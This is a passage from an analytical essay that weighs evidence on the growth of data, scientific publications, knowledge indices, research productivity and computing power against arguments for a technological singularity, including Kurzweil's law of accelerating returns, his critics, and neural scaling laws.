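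Hilbert (2017), in *Information Quantity*, extended the storage figures to 2014. They rise from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 4.6 zettabytes in 2014, or about 30% a year. (An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes.) He counted every device as if it were full, so the figures measure storage capacity rather than the amount of information stored. Growth from 2007 to 2014 works out to about 47% a year, but Hilbert used a different mix of estimates for those years, so part of the acceleration may not be real.

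In the newest official count, China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025, 27% more than the year before and about 27% of the world total, according to People's Daily Online's *中国2025年のデータ生成総量、世界の約27％を占める* (2026). That share implies a world total of roughly 190 zettabytes. Lorenzo Larini, head of the market research firm IDC, gave a world figure of 6.9 petabytes (6.9 million gigabytes) a second, or about 218 zettabytes a year, in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (2026). IDC expects 17.1 petabytes a second in 2029, which would mean growth of about 25% a year.

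Very little of this data is kept. China had 2.53 zettabytes in storage, less than 5% of what it produced in 2025. IDC forecast that data creation would grow by 23% a year from 2020 to 2025 and storage capacity by 19.2%, according to the trade publication FutureCIO, so storage would fall further behind. Larini adds that only a tenth of the world's data is original content. Tang (2026) reported in *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* that system software and AI generated more than half of China's output, overtaking connected devices, previously the largest source. The volume of data can therefore double without anyone learning anything new.

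Totals from different studies also cannot be combined into a trend. Hilbert (2015), in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories*, compared two estimates for the year 2000 that differ by a factor of 300, because one team counted unique information and the other counted the capacity to store and communicate it. Hilbert's own totals count bytes after the best available compression, while IDC has counted them uncompressed. Comparing Hilbert's 4.6 zettabytes of installed storage in 2014 with the 7.9 zettabytes for 2021 in IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* therefore gives a misleading growth rate of 8% a year, which would be a sharp slowdown.

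For human intelligence, how much information reaches a mind matters more than how much exists. Hilbert's review cites Bohn and Short, who estimated that from 1980 to 2008 the hours Americans spent taking in information rose by 2.6% a year and the bytes they took in rose by 5.4% a year. Most of those bytes were video. Byte counts can be misleading even in biology. Hilbert and López note that the DNA in one adult can store more information than all the world's technological devices of 2007 combined, but almost all of that DNA consists of copies of a single genome in trillions of cells.

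### Publications since the seventeenth century

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price was storing a complete set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* at home when he noticed that the height of each year's stack grew exponentially. By 1960 he had concluded that scientific knowledge had grown by 4.7% a year since the seventeenth century, doubling every 15 years, according to The Takeaway's *The Half-Life of Facts*. However, he had measured the height of the journals, which shows only how much was published.

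Later counts give similar growth rates, though the rates depend on the database. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a selective index of journals, and found growth of about 3% a year, or a doubling in about 24 years. In a later paper with the same main title, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases reaching back to the seventeenth century and found average growth of 4.10% a year, or a doubling in 17.3 years, though the rate varied between periods.

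| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| To about 1810 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| About 1815 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952 to 2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Publications grew slightly faster in the mid-nineteenth century than they have since 1952, although science is now far larger. If each discovery made later ones easier by enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, the growth rate should have kept rising, but it has not done so over two hundred years. As Bornmann and colleagues suggest, wars and depressions explain part of the dip between the two periods, but they do not explain why growth since 1952 has been no faster than in the mid-nineteenth century.

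There is no clear sign of a ceiling either. Price expected one because people and money for research are limited. Bornmann and colleagues rejected a single S-curve because a single exponential fitted better for publications as a whole. In the physical and technical sciences, however, the S-curve fitted slightly better, and a chain of exponentials with different rates fitted much better than both. They also used running totals of everything published up to each year, in which a recent slowdown would barely show, just as slower population growth took decades to show in the number of people.

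Most of the growth in scientific papers seems to come from an increase in the number of scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite work by Fanelli and Larivière, who followed more than 40,000 researchers and found that, after adjusting for co-authorship, individual publication rates had not risen in a century. Bornmann and colleagues also warn that scientists can split one result into several papers, and that more publications don't necessarily mean more knowledge that people can act on.

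### The claim that knowledge doubles every 12 hours

People quote a much faster rate in talks and business articles. It comes from a 2013 article on the website Industry Tap, which the futurist Gerd Leonhard reposted as *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours*. The article credits the designer Buckminster Fuller with a "Knowledge Doubling Curve", on which knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. It puts the average doubling time in 2013 at 13 months and cites IBM for a fall to 12 hours once the "internet of things" is in place.

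Fuller died in 1983, so the last two figures are not his. The article gives no unit of knowledge or method of counting it. The two fields it cites, nanotechnology (doubling every two years) and clinical knowledge (every 18 months), both grow more slowly than the supposed average.

The IBM figure probably goes back to a 2006 white paper, *The Toxic Terabyte*, which projected that the world's "information base" would be doubling every 11 hours by 2010. Even as a forecast about data, this was wrong. If stored data had doubled every 12 hours from Hilbert's total for 2014, the number of bits would have passed the number of atoms in the observable universe, about $10^{80}$, in just over three months.

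Such claims predate the article. In a mailing-list post, *Knowledge Doubling Time & Singularity?*, Frederick Mann (2002) collected several that contradict one another. One author, citing a 1992 teachers' conference, claimed that knowledge had doubled every five years since 1960 and would double every 73 days by 2020. That rate would multiply knowledge 32-fold in a year. Another author put the doubling time at eight years, falling to one year by 2020.

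Anders Sandberg (2002) replied by asking where the numbers came from. He compared them to other dramatic statistics that people repeat to support a popular position but never check. He thought that counts of journals, papers or doctoral theses could measure progress only if the average knowledge in each stayed constant and economic changes did not affect the counts. Publication counts do not meet these conditions, but they are at least counts of real items.

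### An index built from citations

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge does not explode but increases linearly over time*, tried to measure knowledge itself. They treated each publication as an indivisible piece of knowledge and each citation as a link, and built a network from them for each year. Their "knowledge quantification index" estimates how much uncertainty the links remove, compared with the same publications without links.

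Uncertainty is used here in the information-theory sense, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one item. Picking out one of 1,024 unconnected papers takes 10 questions. If citations arrange the papers into families that descend from a few earlier works, someone who knows that arrangement needs fewer questions. The team calculated a value for every paper and added them up. A large set of papers with little structure scores low. A few much-cited works account for most of the total, with about 9% of publications holding 91% of the measured knowledge.

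Wang and colleagues applied the index to 213 million publications and 1.76 billion citations. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index rose in a nearly straight line from 1920, the first year with enough citations to calculate it. From some year on, the index also grew in a straight line for each of the 19 disciplines and for 7.6 million US patents. They conclude that the "knowledge explosion" is a misunderstanding of the information explosion, and that the singularity may not be achievable soon.

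The result depends heavily on the index. The team also used computers to grow artificial networks with randomly placed links, which contain no knowledge. In two of the three standard types, the index again rose in a straight line while the number of points grew exponentially. The team takes the match as evidence of a universal pattern, but it could equally mean that the index rises by a fixed amount whenever a network of this kind doubles in size, regardless of what the papers contain. The index would then be a roughly logarithmic scale, like Elo ratings in chess.

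The patents are some evidence that the index is not just the logarithm of the count. Their number grew much more slowly than the number of publications, yet their index also followed a straight line. However, the straight lines have bends, which the authors say create an illusion of exponential growth. But a series of straight stretches, each steeper than the one before, does accelerate over the long run.

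The index also doesn't distinguish citations that refute a paper from those that confirm it, so both strengthen the network equally. As a separate check, the team looked at how long mathematicians took to prove conjectures and found no significant change in sixty years. But this check covers only proved conjectures, so it leaves out the hardest recent ones.

Xiangyi Meng, a network scientist who was not involved in the study, called the linear result "surprising" and "somewhat pessimistic" in Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024). He thought knowledge might turn out to grow somewhat faster than linearly, and that research funding might be a better measure of effort than the number of papers, because papers vary so much in quality.

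### Research productivity

Economists avoid the problem of a universal unit by choosing fields in which the output has one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress in such fields with the effort behind it. They defined research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the output}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

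The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that higher salaries do not count as more research effort.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, but the effective number of researchers working to sustain it rose 18-fold. By the definition above, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, or by nearly 7% a year.

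Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had also declined in most of the other areas they studied. These were yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat, approvals of new drugs, years of life saved by medical research on cancer and heart disease, and the growth of US firms. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth in productivity has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

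The main objection is to measuring research output as percentage growth, because each percentage point requires a larger absolute gain as the total rises. The definition counts adding 2,000 transistors to a chip that has 2,000 as the same progress as adding a billion to a chip that has a billion. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 100,000-fold over the same period. Bloom and colleagues used percentages because they were testing growth theories in which a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. Their data refute those theories but do not show that scientists have become less able or that discoveries have become smaller in absolute terms. The independent researcher Alexey Guzey also objected to the figure for the whole economy because it relies on total factor productivity (the part of economic output that labour and capital do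 not explain), which he considers a poor measure of innovation.

How fast the difficulty rises matters more for the argument from growth. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings of transistor count, so each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. People could not have sustained that increase indefinitely, because the population grows slowly. But if machines did the research, and each doubling of chip performance doubled the number of artificial researchers, their number would grow much faster than the difficulty.

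In the previous section's equation for artificial researchers, the chip record corresponds to $\psi \approx 0.8$, which gives hyperbolic growth. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy corresponds to about −2, which gives growth slower than exponential. The same paper therefore supports opposite forecasts, depending on whether AI research resembles chip design or the economy at large. Both forecasts assume that machines could do all of the work.

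### Chollet's case for linear progress

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader version of the argument, without economic data, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He observed that the number of scientists, the number of papers and the amount of computing power had all grown exponentially, yet progress in every field he knew looked roughly linear. Physics may have advanced less from 1940 to 1990 than in the fifty years before. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but he judged that the stock of good algorithms was only a few times better.

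Chollet's explanation is that the first people in a field take the easiest important discoveries. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 units of effort. On average, the first collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially from one researcher to the next, so exponentially growing resources produce steady progress.

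The three averages do not fit an exponential well. With a constant ratio, the third researcher's average would have been about 120, half of what the simulation gave. The decline also follows from assuming a fixed pool of discoveries, and Chollet acknowledged that with an unlimited pool, progress would be proportional to effort. He allowed for new fields opening up but assumed that their supply runs down in the same way. He wrote that he had no data and had not tried to gather any.

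The more basic reply is that Chollet has no agreed measure of progress. Whether physics advanced more before 1940 or after is a judgement, and it may depend on whether discoveries are rated by their economic effect or by how much they changed the theory. Chollet later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who had asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries. The physicists tended to favour work from the early twentieth century. These comparisons are better evidence than one person's impression, but they are still opinions, and the value of recent work may take decades to become clear.

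Chollet applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. In his model, each discovery helps the AI make the next one faster but is less valuable than the last. The loss of value outweighs the gain in speed, so progress eventually slows towards zero. He conceded that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. That early growth might be enough for a fast transition.

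### Whether papers have become less disruptive

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, asked whether new work still displaces old work. Their measure, the CD index, looks at which later papers cite a given paper and which cite the sources in its reference list:

$$CD = \frac{n_{\text{paper only}} - n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{paper only}} + n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{sources only}}}$$

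The score approaches 1, and the paper counts as disruptive, if later authors cite it without citing its sources, while the score approaches −1 if they always cite both. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and patents showed a similar decline from 1980. Meng cites this trend as a reason to expect knowledge to grow more slowly than the number of publications.

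Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the fall to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot show that later papers cite the same sources, so a single later citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Such gaps are more common for older papers, which makes past research look more disruptive than it was. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they adjust for these papers. Other critics point to longer reference lists. A paper with 50 references is much more likely than one with 10 to share a source with later papers, so its score tends to be lower even if it is just as original.

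These criticisms leave the size of the decline very uncertain. Even in the original figures, the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew rapidly. Average disruptiveness could therefore fall sharply without any drop in the number of breakthroughs, and a constant number of breakthroughs each year would fit linear progress better than explosive growth or a standstill.

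### Text as training data

Unlike these trends, language models link the growth of information directly to intelligence, because developers train them on digitised text, and scaling laws (covered in the next section) relate their performance to the amount of data and computing power. Only a tiny part of the world's data is suitable for training them. According to Tang, AI training and use in China consumed 199 exabytes of data of all kinds in 2025, 43% more than the year before but under 0.4% of the data the country produced.

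Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The estimate accounts for text quality and repeated training on the same text. At about four bytes per token, 300 trillion tokens come to 1.2 petabytes. By Larini's figure, the world now generates that much data in less than a fifth of a second.

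Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the whole available stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had. Until then, developers could enlarge training sets much faster than people write, because they were drawing on text accumulated over generations. Digitisation had made this possible. According to Hilbert, the digital share of the world's stored information rose from less than 1% in 1986 to more than 99.5% by 2014.

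Once developers have used the existing stock of human writing, new writing will add to it only as fast as people write. Larger training sets will then have to come from private text, images and video, or text that models generate. Model-generated text is most useful where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Generating and checking that text takes computing power, so a shortage of human writing need not stop progress as long as computing power keeps growing.

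## Computing power and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil built his case on computing power because machines cannot think without it and it has a longer record of rapid growth than any other quantity in the argument from growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that computing power per dollar had grown faster than exponentially for a century and would continue to do so after any particular technology reached its limits. He added his best-known predicted dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

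### Five technologies on one curve

Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many instructions per second each delivered per 1,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five successive technologies: electromechanical tabulators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. His points therefore curve upwards on a logarithmic chart.

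Moore's law describes only the last of the five technologies, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that as one levels off, engineers turn to another with more room to improve, and the overall curve continues. He thought the sixth technology would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

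His explanation is feedback. Let $V$ be computing per dollar, $W$ the knowledge of how to build computers and $N$ the amount people spend on computing. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers help people gain knowledge:

$$V = c_1 W \qquad\qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V$$

If spending $N$ stays constant, $V$ grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially at a rate $n$, the solution is

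$$V(t) = V_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{k}{n}\left(e^{nt}-1\right)\right]$$

where $k$ is the growth rate at the start. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. (The solution in Kurzweil's essay has an exponent that rises with the square of time, which is a milder acceleration, but the curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.) The model has no term for rising difficulty, although the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold.

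Kurzweil acknowledges that a double exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date. He uses "singularity" to mean a period in which change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow.

### From calculations to human-level AI

To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimated the computing capacity of a brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. On his curve, 1,000 dollars would buy that much computing power in about 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains in about 2049. He didn't think the brain estimate had to be accurate, because if computing power doubles every year, a 1,000-fold error moves the date by only ten years.

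In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He assumed that by the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars would buy $10^{26}$ calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, for a total of $10^{35}$ calculations per second. That is a billion times the $10^{26}$ calculations per second of ten billion human brains, using the book's rounder figure of $10^{16}$ per brain.

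The billion is a ratio of calculations, so it is a ratio of intelligence only if intelligence is proportional to calculation. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence and devoted much of the essay to software. He thought the most promising route was to scan the brain in detail and copy its methods, though he also expected people to train large artificial neural networks to understand language.

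He also argued for a fast transition without relying on the curve. He wrote that once a machine reaches human level, it will soar past that level, because machines can copy what they have learned. In his example, researchers spent years training one computer to recognise speech, and anyone could then download the result in seconds. A person who learns French cannot pass it on that way. This is a good reason to expect human-level machines to be more useful than people, but it doesn't establish how far past human level machines would go, or how quickly.

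### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second by 2010 | They passed it in 2013 |
| 1,000 dollars buys the same by about 2023 | A leading graphics card of 2022 fell short by a factor of 50 to 400 |
| Microprocessor clock speeds double about every three years | They have risen by about half since 2004 |
| Moore's law ends by 2019 | Transistor counts were still rising in 2022 |
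| Three-dimensional circuits then take over | Manufacturers stack memory chips, but flat silicon processors remain standard |
| Computers read and model documents by the 2010s | Language models began to do so late in that decade |

The second row is the most important because it tests the quantity that Kurzweil charted. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in 2022 for 1,599 dollars and performs about 83 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or 52 trillion per 1,000 dollars. Kurzweil's prediction was almost 400 times higher. He had assumed that machines would save money by using the simpler calculations that neural networks need. The card does about eight times as many of those, but that is still nearly 50 times too few. Adjusting for inflation would close less than half of the gap.

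Yet growth was still fast. Kurzweil's fitted curve gives 2.5 billion calculations per second per 1,000 dollars in 2000. From there to the graphics card, the doubling time is 15 to 18 months, depending on the kind of calculation counted. Part of that gain came from a one-time switch from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Among graphics chips released from 2006 to 2021, the research institute Epoch AI found a doubling time of about two and a half years. Exponential growth therefore continued, but the doubling time became longer, whereas Kurzweil's law required it to keep shrinking.

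In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that computing per dollar had risen a billionfold since he was a student and would do so again in the next 25 years. The predicted rise would require a doubling every ten months, three times as fast as Epoch AI's figure.

Kurzweil noted in his essay that smaller transistors are also faster, so each doubling of their number had quadrupled computing power. But clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, stopped rising at its earlier rate around 2004, when chips running at nearly 4 gigahertz began to produce more heat than manufacturers could cheaply remove. The fastest desktop chips now run at about 6 gigahertz, and on the old trend they would run at several hundred. Engineers added more processors to each chip instead, which helps only with work that programmers can divide into parallel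 parts, such as running neural networks.

Kurzweil's forecasts about daily life were weaker. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he expected people in 2009 to have constant high-speed wireless access and ordinary-looking glasses that write images directly onto the retina. The wireless access arrived within a few years of that date, but people still do not commonly wear such glasses.

In late 2026, Kurzweil's 2029 date looks much better than the hardware forecasts behind it. AI systems converse fluently, write working software and solve mathematics problems that few people can. The dispute is now about how reliably they handle long and unfamiliar tasks, and it is unclear whether three years will settle it. If the date proves right, Kurzweil will have been partly lucky, because developers did not copy the brain from scans and made up for the shortfall in computing per dollar by spending far more.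 Still, his model included growing expenditure, and he was right that an error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would not matter much.

### Modis's objections and Kurzweil's reply

Modis objected first to how Kurzweil judged his fits. Kurzweil had fitted an exponential to the gross domestic product of the United States and relied on its R-squared, a measure of correlation, which was close to 1. A high R-squared shows that two curves rise together, but one may still describe the other poorly. Two straight lines, one nearly flat and one nearly vertical, correlate perfectly. Modis fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that it fit about three times better on a stricter measure of error.

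Modis is right about R-squared. But an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so an S-curve with an adjustable ceiling can never fit worse. A better fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is real. Modis expected US growth to slow progressively from 2013, but it has since averaged somewhat more than in the previous ten years.

Modis's second objection is that far too little growth remains for a singularity. Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" where an exponential seems to shoot upwards. An exponential has no such point, so Modis reinterpreted the knee as the time when growth begins to affect society seriously. He placed it at about 7% of the ceiling for American oil, 8% for world population and 12.5% for transistors per chip. From these cases he concluded that a trend at its knee has at most 14-fold growth left, or roughly one order of magnitude.

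This depends on choosing the bends by eye and on knowing the ceilings. For transistors, Modis based the ceiling on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more chip generations, which would multiply the count by less than eight. The chip he had in mind, Intel's Poulson of 2012, had 3.1 billion transistors. By Thorstad's figures, the best chip of 2022 had 114 billion, 37 times as many, or about 18 times as many if we count just one of the two pieces of silicon joined to make it. His ceilings for the Internet were also wrong. He thought American use had levelled off at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%.

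In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complained that he had made the same point about S-curves himself. He wrote that transistors per chip measure only one technology, that the number of Internet users cannot exceed the number of people, and that the right measure is calculations per second per constant dollar, which had passed through several S-curves without slowing. He calculated from the physics of computation that this measure could still improve by a factor of trillions, about as much as it already had.

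Modis replied that successive S-curves add up to a larger S-curve that also levels off. He cited the discovery of the chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries and then tapered off. Aircraft are another example. Jets replaced propellers, but the speed record for a crewed jet has stood since 1976. Kurzweil called the point irrelevant because computing had kept growing. It had, but past growth does not show when the larger curve will level off.

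Kurzweil also narrowed his law. In the 2001 essay he applied it to "all of technology", but in the reply he dismissed several of Modis's examples because they were not information technologies. The narrower version is easier to defend, but it gives less support to the idea that progress in general is accelerating.

Modis and Kurzweil both made predictions about computing that have failed since 2012. Modis set his ceiling on transistors far too low. He also expected demand for computing power to fade, as demand for faster cars had, but AI has increased it. Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing per dollar would keep improving, but the improvement has not accelerated as he expected. His main mechanism, the replacement of one computing technology by another, has not been tested again, since no sixth technology has replaced the silicon chip. The evidence that another replacement will come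 in time is still the four that happened over a century.

The two also disagreed about lists Modis had gathered of the great turning points since the Big Bang. Kurzweil used them to show that such events come ever closer together. Modis admitted that the data were poor and that one list consisted of his own guesses. An exponential fitted to the data put the next turning points in 2009 and 2015, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. An S-curve fitted slightly better and put the next two in 2033 and 2078. The exponential's predictions have plainly failed. But Modis raised the possibility that there is no acceleration, because people remember more of what happened recently and would naturally crowd any such list towards the present.

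### Nordhaus's search for signs in the economy

If cheap computing were about to transform the economy, statistics might show early signs. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for them. He accepted that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. But people need food and other goods that information cannot replace, and production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information.

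In his model, the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace other inputs with computing, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by shifting so much work to it that it takes a growing share of their costs, and the economy's growth rate increasingly depends on how fast computing improves. When it is below 1, computing takes a shrinking share of costs, and the inputs that improve slowly limit growth however good computers become.

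Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and a 10% yearly improvement in capital. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80 wages were growing at 200% a year, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an earlier draft of his paper, observes that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation is constant.

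He then applied six tests to US data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Ambiguous: about 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes: up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
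| Information takes a rising share of capital | Yes, though the share of computers themselves had recently fallen |
| Hidden gains from computing show up in other industries | No |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. By extending the two positive trends, he estimated that it was about a century or more away. Data on consumer spending did not support a near singularity either. Across 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending.

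The tests are useful because they check for effects instead of assuming them, but their data end by 2015, before language models. He also estimated the dates by extending trends in straight lines, although the interesting quantities accelerate in his own model. For example, he assumed that capital's share would rise at a constant pace from about 40% to the required 80%.

A deeper problem is that the elasticity could change. Nordhaus gives the example of aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite. Cheap computing has limited effect while a job still needs one person, and that can remain the case until shortly before the job needs nobody. A slow economy in 2014 is therefore better evidence that a transition had not begun than that it could not begin soon.

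### What more computing has bought

Nordhaus's question about the economy can also be asked about single tasks, by measuring how much better a program performs when it gets more computing. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects records of computing use and performance in five fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation in performance explained by computing |
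|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% across forecasts |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the time trend |

Thompson and colleagues found that multiplying computing power by ten adds a fixed amount to output, so exponential growth in computing yields linear progress. Economists usually assume instead that output follows a power law in its inputs, so that multiplying an input by ten multiplies output by some fixed factor.

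In chess and weather forecasting, each further gain in depth or detail multiplies the computing needed. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves. If each position offers ten moves, every extra move it looks ahead multiplies the work by ten, so looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing.

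The evidence is uneven, however. In protein folding, the team found computing figures for only five models in about 200 papers. The oil result comes from one company, after the team dropped three others because their data were too few or looked unreliable. It also combines two very large effects that nearly cancel out. More computing raised the success rate, but the rate at a given level of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. Such a relationship can't hold for long because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

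The effects of computing and software are also hard to separate, because both improved over the same years. In the chess calculation, factors other than computing explain only 12% of the variation. Yet the same paper cites a study in which a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 computer, would have played at about the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. Better software must therefore account for a large part of the progress, and some of its contribution was probably counted as an effect of computing.

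Kurzweil's reply to Modis contains an even more striking case. The optimisation expert Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. This counts against the idea that hardware improves rapidly while software does not. But the gain was in the speed of solving a problem that computers could already solve in principle, and few problems have seen gains that large.

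### Thorstad's argument and the choice of scale

Thorstad uses the five fields in one of his main arguments against a rapid jump. If performance rises linearly while computing power rises exponentially, then exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. Hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster still. He invites opponents who dislike his measures to propose others that show exponential improvement.

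Chess odds are one such measure, since every 400 Elo points multiply them by ten. The 242 points from ten times the computing multiply a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four:

$$\text{odds} \propto C^{\,0.6}$$

where $C$ is computing. This is the power law that economists expected to find. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average from 1957 to 2019, which means that their odds grew by 24% a year and doubled about every three years.

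Only the units change in this calculation, not the programs, and the choice of units matters more the further one program is ahead. In 2021 the leading program, Stockfish, had a rating 665 points above the highest that any human has reached, which makes it a 46-to-1 favourite against a player with that rating. Each tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points to a program's rating. One such increase would quadruple Stockfish's odds to about 185 to 1, but would raise the share of points it could expect to win only from 97.9% to 99.5%.

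Linear growth in Elo points therefore does not establish linear growth in intelligence, but this does little to help Thorstad's opponents. He also asks them to explain why their measure should matter for designing better machines, and a chess program with four times the odds of winning is no better at designing chess programs. Settling the dispute would require a scale tied to something relevant to the argument, such as how much research a system can do in a given time.

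Chess ratings also show how fast progress can be on the supposedly slow scale. A rating of 2,200 is the usual standard for a master, and the highest human rating is 2,882. At 37.6 points a year, machines would cross that range in 18 years, which is slow for an "explosion" but within a single human generation.

### Scaling laws

For neural networks, researchers can measure returns more carefully, because they can train similar models with different amounts of computing. A neural scaling law describes how a model's error falls as training computing $C$ rises:

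$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

A language model's error $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. $L_\infty$ is the part of the error that no amount of computing can remove, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the rest, the reducible error, falls as computing grows. If $\alpha = 0.05$, ten times the computing cuts the reducible error by about 11%, since $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$. Halving it takes $2^{20}$ times the computing, or about a million times as much.

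| Computing multiplied by | Reducible error left, $\alpha = 0.05$ | Reducible error left, $\alpha = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 71% |
| 100 | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 13% |

The exponent of 0.05 is now mainly of historical interest. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated it in 2020 without allowing for a floor. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text. Their formula, which includes a floor, implies an exponent of about 0.15 when developers balance model size and training text. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much the apparent returns depend on training methods and the assumed floor.

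Thorstad points out in a note that these laws fall short even of the proportional returns that Chalmers needed for his argument. In leading versions, a single scarce input can also limit progress, so more computing stops helping if the supply of text does not grow with it.

The choice of units matters for scaling laws, as it does for chess. The error is a logarithm of probability, so if it falls by 0.01 per token (in natural logarithms), the probability that the model assigns to a 1,000-token document rises about 22,000-fold. Again, neither number measures how much more intelligent the model is. The law predicts average error, not which skills a model will have, and some skills have appeared quite suddenly as models grew. Thorstad accepts that such jumps occur but thinks nobody has shown why a series of them should lead to superintelligence.

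Since about 2024, developers have also used large amounts of computing to train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and to let models reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, introduced that year, showed scores on a mathematics competition rising by a roughly constant amount each time the computing for either purpose was multiplied by the same factor. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in older fields. But the new methods produced abilities that a larger model trained only to predict text would have been slow to reach, so the old scaling law is a poor guide to total progress.

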